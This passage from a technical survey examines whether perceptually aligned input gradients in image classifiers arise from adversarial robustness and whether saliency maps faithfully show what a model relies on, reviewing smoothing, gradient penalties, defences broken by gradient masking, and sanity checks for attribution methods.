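Randomized smoothing begins with a network *f* that returns class probabilities. To classify an image, it adds different random noise to many copies of the image, runs *f* on each copy and averages the results:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta)\right]$$

A perturbation that fools *f* at one exact point has little effect on an average over a wide region. The method also comes with a guarantee, which nobody can yet compute for large adversarially trained networks. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two highest averaged probabilities, no perturbation with an l2 norm below

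$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can change the label. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. In practice one estimates the average from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

To edit an image towards a class *t*, Kaur and colleagues followed the gradient of the average logit, which they estimated from *N* = 20 noisy copies:

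$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x S_t(x+\eta_i)$$

This estimate is right on average because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The cross-entropy loss of the smoothed classifier takes the logarithm of an average, and they knew of no estimate of its gradient that is right on average. Images made using this loss looked less like the target class.

They compared three ImageNet networks. Following the standard network's gradient gave a grainy version of the original photograph, while the smoothed and the adversarially trained networks both produced features of the target class. At a noise level of σ = 1, the edits tended to form a single coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 they scattered parts of the object over the picture. The guarantee can't explain these edits, because they were allowed an l2 distance of up to 40, far more than it would cover at these noise levels.

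The averaging may matter less than the training, since Kaur and colleagues had trained the underlying network on noisy images and got nearly as good edits with a single noisy copy per step. This test doesn't fully separate the two, because fresh noise at each of 300 steps also averages out to some extent. They also tried a network trained adversarially for smoothing and, judging by eye, saw no large difference in the images, even though that network has much stronger robustness guarantees.

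### Small training budgets

Someone who wants readable gradients for debugging may not need robustness to attacks and would rather keep the model accurate. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, kept adversarial training but used smaller perturbations. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity limits from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD.

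| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Even adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 produced gradients that followed the object in the image. On CIFAR-10, training with the smallest budget did not reduce clean accuracy, so the networks gained readable gradients with almost no drawback. Large attacks on the adversarially trained networks, with a budget of 32/255, often turned the image into a picture of another class, such as a cat into a dog.

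Aggarwal and colleagues describe these networks as not very robust, which is true by the usual standard of 8/255. But the network trained at 1/255 still got a third of the images right under an attack four times as large as those it was trained on, while the standard network got almost none. The experiment therefore shows that a little robustness is enough for readable gradients, but it doesn't show that a network with no robustness can have them.

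They also measured whether a network trained only on image labels can locate the object, which is useful to know when debugging. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, they counted a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together.

| Training budget, as listed in the paper | Correct box | Correct box and species | Correct species |
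|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 60.37% | 50.0% | 81.12% |
| 0.5 | 77.93% | 61.03% | 78.69% |
| 1 | 74.55% | 55.89% | 75.88% |
| 2 | 69.93% | 50.10% | 70.02% |

The smallest budget gave the best bounding boxes, with results close to those of a specialised localisation method that got both box and species right for 62.29% of images. Larger budgets made both localisation and classification worse, which fits the intermediate optimum that Srinivas and colleagues later described. Telling bird species apart depends on fine detail, and even the smallest budget lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

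### Penalising the gradient directly

Adversarial training with a small budget acts roughly as a penalty on gradient size. But when Gong and colleagues applied such a penalty directly, their gradient maps stayed unstructured. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that such penalties can fail because of the ReLU, which may explain Gong and colleagues' result.

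To reduce the penalty, training has to compute how the input gradient responds to small changes in the weights. A ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so the input gradient jumps when a change in the weights pushes a unit across zero. The computed derivative doesn't capture this jump. GELU and SiLU are similar to ReLU but curve smoothly near zero. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues put each function into the same pretrained ResNet-50 and trained every version with both methods on ImageNet. They then tested the trained models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, using an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

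| Function | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The penalty ruined the network when it used ReLU, but came within three points of adversarial training with a smooth activation function. On a Swin Transformer, a newer type of network that already uses smooth functions, the penalty gave 77.78% clean accuracy and 51.58% accuracy under attack, compared with 77.20% and 56.12% for adversarial training. Training with the penalty took about 63% of the computing time of adversarial training and used no adversarial examples.

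The gradients of the two robust transformers looked much alike, and both resembled the input image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the correlation between the logarithm of the gradient's size at each pixel and the logarithm of the edge strength there. It was +0.56 for both robust networks and −0.45 for the standard one, so the standard network's gradients tend to be largest in flat areas, such as a plain wall.

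Good results against attacks can be misleading if a defence causes gradient masking, in which the gradient leads attacks astray although adversarial examples exist nearby. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks for this:

- AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, so masking cannot mislead it.
- Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02%.
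- Adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network, whose gradients are reliable, should fool a network that merely masks its own. They worked less well than a direct PGD attack, leaving 63.59% accuracy instead of 54%.

The robustness therefore seems genuine. A model can have gradients that look like the image without attacks or noise during training, though the penalty is itself a way of making the model robust.

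### Training the gradient to point at other classes

In all these methods, readable gradients are a by-product of robustness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) instead trained networks to have readable gradients and then measured how robust they were.

The difficulty is to do this without bringing in robustness some other way. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) describes how to transfer robustness by training one network to match a robust network's input gradients. But a network that matches both the outputs and the gradients of a robust one will behave like it near every training image. Ganz and colleagues therefore regarded this test as circular. They trained only on clean images, and added a term to the loss that depends on the gradient's direction and ignores its size:

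$$L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_c\left[1-\cos\left(\nabla_x S_c(x),\; g_c(x)\right)\right]$$

The target *g_c(x)* is a direction that should make the image *x* look more like class *c*, and λ sets how strongly training enforces it. Three of the four kinds of target use *g_c(x)* = *r_c* − *x*, which points from *x* towards an image *r_c* that represents the class. This image is one fixed training image, the average image of the class, or the image nearest to *x* in a small sample from the class.

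The fourth kind uses a diffusion model that estimates scores both for one class and for images in general. Subtracting the general score from the class score estimates the gradient of a Bayes optimal classifier for an image with some noise added. With too little noise the two scores are almost the same, and with too much their difference has little to do with the image, so the method uses a moderate amount.

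Ganz and colleagues tested the extra term on a toy dataset, with points from two classes in alternating clusters along a line in a plane. A standard network classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran close to the line, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. With the extra term and nearest-neighbour targets, the boundary was much further from the points, and accuracy under the same attack was 75.5%.

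For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 networks and attacked them with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | l2 attack, 0.5 | l-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
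| Adversarial, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Large edits made with these networks produced recognisable features of the target class, although training had shaped the gradient only at the original photographs. When Ganz and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 2, accuracy under the l2 attack rose from 22.53% to 55.39%, and the edited images looked more like their target classes. So training for alignment makes a network more robust.

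On CIFAR-10, though, the diffusion targets lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as l2 adversarial training did, and gave less protection against l2 attacks. They did better in settings where adversarial training performs poorly. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the network with diffusion targets reached 74.79% clean accuracy and 65.96% under l2 attack, against 54.99% and 46.04% for l2 adversarial training. Diffusion targets also did better with a vision transformer trained from scratch, and against l2 attacks with twice the perturbation budget used in training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two methods were about level.

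Ganz and colleagues also found the effect in older convolutional networks and in a network without convolutions or attention, which suggests that it does not depend on one architecture. AutoAttack offers some protection against mistaking gradient masking for robustness, and they also tested changes that need no gradient, such as blurring the image or lowering its contrast. Under the blurring attack, the network trained with diffusion targets kept 51.54% accuracy, compared with 28.03% for the l2 adversarially trained one. Once trained, their classifiers are ordinary networks with no random steps that could interfere with an attack.

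It is harder to show that readability itself causes the robustness. Training can still shrink the gradient even when the loss leaves out its size, and a smaller gradient would also help against attacks. The simple targets also include the term −*x* for every class, so the loss pulls the gradients of rival classes towards one another. A small perturbation then tends to raise or lower rival scores together, and the label depends only on their differences. This could make a network more robust even if its gradients were unreadable.

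That side effect can't explain the diffusion result, because subtracting the general score removes most of what the classes have in common. But the diffusion targets are the gradients of a classifier for noisy images, so they may pass on some of the smoothness that comes from training with noise.

### Edges as a target

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a simpler target on full-size ImageNet photographs. They trained a network so that the gradients of its likely classes matched a map of the image's edges, without penalizing the gradient's size. The network reached 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack, about 60% of the AutoAttack accuracy that adversarial training achieved. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. However, an edge map is the same for every class, so the gradients of rival classes again become more alike, which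 may account for part of the gain in robustness.

In a variant of the experiment, they matched the saliency map, rather than the gradient, to the edges. The saliency map keeps only the gradient's absolute values. Training succeeded and the maps looked like the image, but the network was not robust. The signs of the gradient flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, which does not show in the absolute values. A saliency map can therefore outline an object clearly even if the model is no more robust than before.

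### Readable attacks on a fragile model

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed the general hypothesis that a model is robust if the attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. To support it, they built a classifier that has readable gradients without adversarial training. The classifier works in three steps.

1. Shrink the image to several resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across for CIFAR images), enlarge each copy again, and stack the copies into one input. Each copy also gets random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour.
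2. Predict the class from several layers of the network, because an attack that makes the last layer report a car may leave earlier layers still reporting a dog.
3. Combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class.

Attacks on this classifier produced recognisable changes in the images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. These accuracies were comparable to those of the best adversarially trained models.

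Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that most of that robustness came from gradient masking. Their plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, which trap an attack that follows the gradient. They also tested the original attack by retraining the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real classifier were weak evidence of robustness.

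Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack from known techniques. They made adversarial examples on a version of the model that averages its layers' predictions, then used them to attack the real model. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of the input. The table shows the accuracy that remained at each stage, on 100 test images from each dataset. They trained these models with the public code, so the starting accuracy for CIFAR-10 is lower.

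| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding transfer from the averaging version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These numbers come from a corrected version of the evaluation, because a bug in the first version allowed perturbations larger than the budget. Even within the budget, some of the successful perturbations were interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not. Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that also had interpretable gradients and only modest robustness. The case also weakens any robustness claim based on AutoAttack alone, although the networks of Ganz and colleagues don't use the random inputs or the CrossMax rule that caused the problem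 here.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got readable images out of ordinary pretrained classifiers by building the perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions instead of changing each pixel separately. Since the model is unchanged, much of the readability must come from this restriction on the perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues had raised the same problem with constrained feature visualisation, where one can't tell which parts of the picture come from the model.

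### Resemblance to human vision more broadly

Readable gradients are only one way a model can resemble human vision. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether models that more closely resemble biological vision are also more robust. They took the scores of 118 ImageNet models on 106 benchmarks, which compare models with recordings from primate visual cortex, with human behaviour, or with a performance standard on altered images. They then attacked the models using AutoAttack with l-infinity budgets of at most 1/255, small enough that the models still differed in robustness.

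Average benchmark scores predicted little of the variation in robustness. Neural benchmarks explained at most 13% of it, behavioural benchmarks at most 7.1% and performance benchmarks at most 27%. For the behavioural and performance benchmarks, the relationship was no longer statistically significant at the largest budget. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the higher budgets.

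A few individual benchmarks were much better predictors. Some measure how closely a model's responses to natural textures match those of early visual areas. Others use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and score how often the model classifies them by shape. In their conclusion, Hoak and colleagues describe the useful benchmarks as tests of a preference for texture over shape, but the conflict tests give higher scores to models that prefer shape.

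None of these benchmarks examines input gradients, so the study can't show whether readable gradients imply robustness, but it does make it less likely that robustness follows from human likeness in general. In another case of masking, Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven models with a first stage designed to imitate the visual cortex because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the robustness of such models.

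### Necessity and sufficiency

Perceptually aligned gradients don't require adversarial training, since noise, gradient penalties and direct training of the gradient all produce them. They don't require high robustness either, but some robustness may be necessary, at least for edits that can change each pixel separately. Every network here that produced recognisable edits of that kind was more robust than a standard one. Even the multi-resolution ensemble kept about 11% accuracy under an attack that reduces a standard network's accuracy to zero.

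A model can have readable gradients without being robust, because the direction of the gradient shows what kind of change affects the score but not how much of that change it takes to reach the decision boundary. Suppose a linear classifier's gradient has length 1 and looks exactly like the change that turns a dog into a cat, and that every cat photograph scores 0.01 and every dog photograph −0.01. The classifier labels every photograph correctly, but an l2 perturbation slightly larger than 0.01 is enough to flip any label.

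## Do readable gradients show what the model relies on?

A gradient is readable if people can recognise features of a class in it. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and it can have either property without the other. An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, turns a photograph of a bird into a clear outline, but it would draw the same outline whatever the classifier had learned. The faint, tint-like gradient in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues is faithful but unreadable.

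An input gradient is the exact derivative of the model's score, so in that sense it is always faithful, but people may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Someone debugging a model sees large derivatives on a dog's ear and concludes that the model relied on the ear. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) stated this inference as a testable assumption that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones.

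### The case for robust gradients

*Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations via Adversarial Robustness*, the June 2019 version of the paper by Engstrom, Santurkar and colleagues, argues that part of a clear saliency map of a standard network may come from the method rather than the model, an objection it also makes to constrained feature visualisation. Standard networks are extremely sensitive to adversarial perturbations, but methods that produce clear maps leave these perturbations out by imposing a prior, an assumption about what the picture should look like.

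Santurkar and colleagues call a method model-faithful if it adds no priors or other information when producing an explanation. Robust networks give readable gradients without such additions. Adversarial training introduces the assumption that tiny changes to an image should not matter, so that assumption is part of the model the gradient describes.

This is a good reason to distrust a cleaned-up picture of a standard network, but it is a weak test of faithfulness. The raw gradient of a standard network also adds no prior, so it is equally model-faithful, though it is unreadable. The definition also does not require the largest entries to fall on the pixels that the prediction depends on.

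### Sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how much a clear saliency map can mislead. They reasoned that a map cannot help debug a model if it stays the same when the model changes, and they ran two tests. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. Then they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

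The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces much cleaner maps by setting negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, gave nearly the same map however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients fell in between. This method averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Because that multiplication carries the photograph's shapes into the map, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs in the map no longer correlated with those in the original map.

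Even a plain gradient can pick up edges without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. Across a uniform area, all nine units are in the same state, so the derivative is constant, but it changes at an edge. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks are largest along edges, so for these networks too, an outline of the object is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

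None of the networks in these tests was adversarially trained, so the results show only that the plain gradient passes for standard models. Later work also disputed the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. On images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results depend on how the weights are randomised. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, though passing it is still only a minimum requirement.

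### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a more basic objection, which concerns the quantity that people usually differentiate. Take any classifier and add the same function *g(x)* to all its logits. The probabilities do not change, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

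Adding the same function *g* to every logit leaves the classifier's labels unchanged, but it changes each logit's gradient from ∇*S_c* to ∇*S_c* + ∇*g*, and *g* can be any differentiable function of the image. If *g* is the dot product of the image and a giraffe picture, multiplied by a large enough constant, every logit gradient will look like a giraffe.

The gradient of the log-probability survives this change. With two classes, cat and dog, it is

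$$\nabla_x \log P_{\text{cat}} = (1-P_{\text{cat}})\left(\nabla_x S_{\text{cat}} - \nabla_x S_{\text{dog}}\right)$$

and ∇*g* drops out of the difference. Suppose an image has two pixels, the cat logit is 2*x*₁, the dog logit is *x*₂, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 80%. Now add 10*x*₂ to both logits.

| Gradient of | Original model | After adding 10*x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
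| Dog logit | (0, 1) | (0, 11) |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Log-probability of "cat" | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.4, −0.2) |

A map of the cat logit would give the second pixel no importance in the original model and five times the importance of the first pixel in the altered one, even though the two models are the same classifier. Differentiating the log-probability or the difference between two logits is therefore a safer way to find out why a model prefers one class to another. However, the gradient of the log-probability is close to zero when the model is confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that random disturbances left over from training can then dominate it. The gradient of the difference between two logits does not shrink in this way, but one has to choose the rival class.

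The same problem affects a common test of saliency maps, which deletes pixels and measures the change in the logit. Adding *g* changes this result too, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead. They also show that loss gradients are not completely reliable, because adding a ripple of 0.001 × sin(10,000*x*) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by 10.

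Robust training does not remove the objection. Adversarial attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which *g* does not change, so a robust network with *g* added has the same adversarial loss and is exactly as robust as before. Bojan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation because adversarial training uses those gradients to compute its attacks. This does not follow for logit gradients. It is more plausible for the loss gradient, though a small enough ripple would hardly raise the worst-case loss either.

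All this shows only that training permits a misleading *g*, not that real networks contain one. Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why real gradients are readable. They suggested that it is because the density implied by the logits comes to resemble the density of the data, and tested this on CIFAR-100 with four versions of a ResNet-18. The first had standard training. The second had an extra loss term that pulled the implied density towards the data, the third had a term that pushed it away, and the fourth had a penalty on gradient size. They replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least relevant with the image's mean value, then measured accuracy. The second and fourth networks retained the most accuracy and the third retained the least.

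A network might do well here just by tolerating missing pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of gradients to delete pixels from images shown to the standard network. The gradients of the second and fourth networks identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This is a problem for the test, because a map can apparently score well by locating the object, whichever model it comes from. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that logit gradients reflect an implicit model of the images rather than how the classifier separates classes. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or at least to take them only from networks trained like the second or the fourth.

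### Masking pixels and retraining

Shah and colleagues used a measure called DiffROAR to test the usual assumption that gradients show what a model relies on. DiffROAR builds on an earlier method, "remove and retrain".

1. Train a model, compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit for every image, and rank the pixels by the size of their derivatives.
2. Make two new versions of the dataset. One keeps only the top *k*% of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom *k*%.
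3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each version, and test it on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A positive score means the high-ranked pixels are more informative about the class than the low-ranked ones, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining addresses the problem that masked images are unlike any the original model has seen, so it might fail on them for that reason alone.

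Standard ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores when *k* was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest derivatives were less informative than those with the smallest. Simpler standard networks did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing, but scored above zero on photographs of house numbers. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and larger perturbation budgets in training raised them. In three other architectures, with *k* at 20%, the standard networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while those trained with an l-infinity budget of 6/255 scored about 15. Gradients of the loss gave the same pattern as gradients of the logit.

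Gong and colleagues' later results on ImageNette are less dramatic. Networks trained against l-infinity attacks still had a small advantage, but the standard network showed no reversal, and larger attack budgets did not bring steady gains.

DiffROAR also measures which pixels *can* predict the class, which is slightly different from which pixels the original network relies on, because the accuracy comes from newly trained networks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the new networks learn the same features as the original. When they skipped the retraining, the results varied between architectures and datasets, and both standard and robust gradients passed for the simpler networks. The mask can also carry information. If a robust gradient traces the outline of a monkey, the kept pixels form the shape of a monkey whatever their colours, and a new network could learn from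 that shape.

### A dataset with a known answer

To avoid relying on retrained networks, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew what the model had to use. Each image has two blocks, one above the other, in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes.

Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the fixed pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while those of l2-robust networks highlighted only the digit. This is the best evidence that adversarial training can make gradients more faithful as well as more readable, because the blanking test shows what the networks relied on without using gradients.

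Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their informative features. When they put the digit on top in every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Networks trained on those images were only about 55% accurate when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned hardly anything about digits there that could leak into the gradients.

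A simple example shows how leakage arises. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are 0. A classifier can find the label by adding up the first five numbers. Its gradient is then 1 for each of those five, regardless of which one is informative, and 0 for the rest. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide two-layer network can reach the largest possible margin between the classes with a gradient of this kind, equally large in all five positions. The networks they trained in the standard way behaved like this too.

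If an attacker can change every number by 0.35, they can lower the sum for a label of 1 by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 and flip its sign. A robust classifier has to ignore small values, for instance by counting only the part of each number beyond 0.35 in either direction. The informative number then still counts for at least 0.3 after the attack, and the other four count for nothing. Without an attack, this classifier's gradient is 1 at the informative number and 0 everywhere else, which matches the pattern Shah and colleagues saw in their adversarially trained network. They left open how robust training suppresses leakage in larger networks.

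The example also shows that the standard gradient is accurate. A small change to any of the first five numbers changes the sum, just as faint strokes in the patterned block would change a standard network's score. The mistake is to conclude that the existing pattern affected the score, when the gradient shows only that adding a digit there would. The robust gradient is easier to read correctly, but it can be zero at an input that can still affect the score. If the first number is 1, setting the second to −1 lowers the robust classifier's score from 0.65 to zero, although the derivative at the second number was 0.

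### Newer evidence

Research from 2025 and 2026 often still treats readable gradients as enough to show what a model relies on. Lunk and colleagues, for example, describe the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks as sparse, perceptually aligned and "hence more interpretable". Their theorem explains why the maps are sparse, but it does not establish whether the model relies on the few remaining pixels.

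Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made the maps sparser and made them change less when noise was added to the image. The drawback was that the maps changed more relative to how much the model's output changed. The table gives their results for the plain gradient, where a higher Gini index means a sparser map and a lower instability score is better. The third kind of network was adversarially trained and had an added layer that blurs its internal activations.

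| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Instability relative to output | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Instability relative to output | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Instability relative to output | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

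Two nearly identical outputs from a robust network can have noticeably different gradient maps. These differences are modest outside Fashion MNIST, and a component shared by all the logits could account for part of them, since the maps show logit gradients. Stability is also distinct from faithfulness. Shah and colleagues note that a map that never changes is perfectly stable but explains nothing, and that a faithful map of an unstable model must itself be unstable.

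Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, which is based on how fast accuracy drops as the pixels that a map ranks highest are removed. They report that the blurring layer did not reduce faithfulness by this measure. *Smaller is Better* (2025) also uses ROAD to compare standard, adversarially trained and pruned classifiers of traffic signs. In a study with 65 people by Bhusal and colleagues, participants rated the maps from the networks with blurring as more sufficient and more trustworthy. Those ratings show that people found the maps convincing, but people might also find an edge detector's output convincing.

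### Finding a spurious feature nobody suspects

The most important question for debugging is whether a map would alert someone to a flaw they had not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately creating flaws. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the feature to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if no feature moved more than 10%.

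They then compared maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the plain gradient and the hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
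| Flawed and sound models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The flawed models' maps did mark the tag, so someone who already suspected it could confirm the suspicion. But the sound models' maps marked it nearly as strongly, and on the dog photographs more strongly, although those models ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that maps of untagged images would not alert a user to the flaw. The flawed and sound models' maps did differ, since their similarities were 0.3 to 0.4, which the researchers' own rule of thumb counts as weak. But someone debugging a single model has no sound copy to compare it with, and could not tell from a difference alone that a tag was the cause. The background blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

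Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating of a flawed model was 3, whether or not participants had been warned that the model might rely on spurious features. With only the predictions, the median was 4. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

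*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common scale for comparing explanation methods when the spurious feature is unknown, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some of them may detect it.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested no adversarially trained models, and they suggest that the results of Shah and colleagues might explain some of their own findings. Leakage could well cause the false alarms, since a sound model's gradient might mark the tag's corner for reasons unrelated to the tag. In that case, robust gradients might do better, but they could do worse on images without the tag. A classifier insensitive to small changes, like the one in the example with ten numbers, would have a derivative near zero in the empty corner, even if a complete tag there would decide the label.

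### What a derivative leaves out

Any single gradient has limits, however the model was trained. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) notes that a gradient explanation is only as valid as the local linear approximation behind it and does not directly provide a causal explanation. Removing an object from a photograph changes the image far too much for that approximation to hold.

Gradients also miss interactions between features, as *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) points out. Suppose a score for "bicycle" is the product *x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₁ measures the evidence for a frame and *x*₂ the evidence for handlebars. When both are 0, both derivatives are 0, though raising both to 1 would raise the score to 1. When both are 1, each derivative is 1, which suggests that the two features contribute 2 points in total, but the score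 is only 1.

Saturation causes the opposite error, as with the truck's wheel whose score had reached a plateau. Suppose two wheels each add 1 to the evidence, but the score cannot exceed 1. Both derivatives are then 0, and removing one wheel doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients handle this case better. On the path from a blank image to the full one, the score rises during the first half and then stays flat, so each wheel gets a credit of 0.5 and the credits add up to the score. But the method multiplies the averaged gradients by the image, which is why the bird's outline still appeared when the network's weights were random.

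Adversarial training could make saturation more common, since it rewards a model for keeping its loss nearly flat around each training image. A dark area in a robust model's gradient may then contain a feature the model does not use, or one whose evidence is so strong that a small change makes no difference. To tell these apart, one has to make a larger change to the image and run the model again.

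## How can one wrong prediction be examined by editing the image?

Many small steps along a robust model's input gradient can produce the larger change, because they add up to an edit that people recognise. Santurkar and colleagues applied this method to single mistakes in June 2019. The September version of their paper left this out, but other researchers developed the idea into a way of explaining individual predictions.

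### Amplifying the features behind a decision

For each image, Santurkar and colleagues ranked the entries of the representation by their contribution to the predicted class's logit (activation times weight). They then used feature addition to amplify the top entries in the image, taking 60 steps of length 1 within an l2 budget of 40. The network was trained on Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 3.5.

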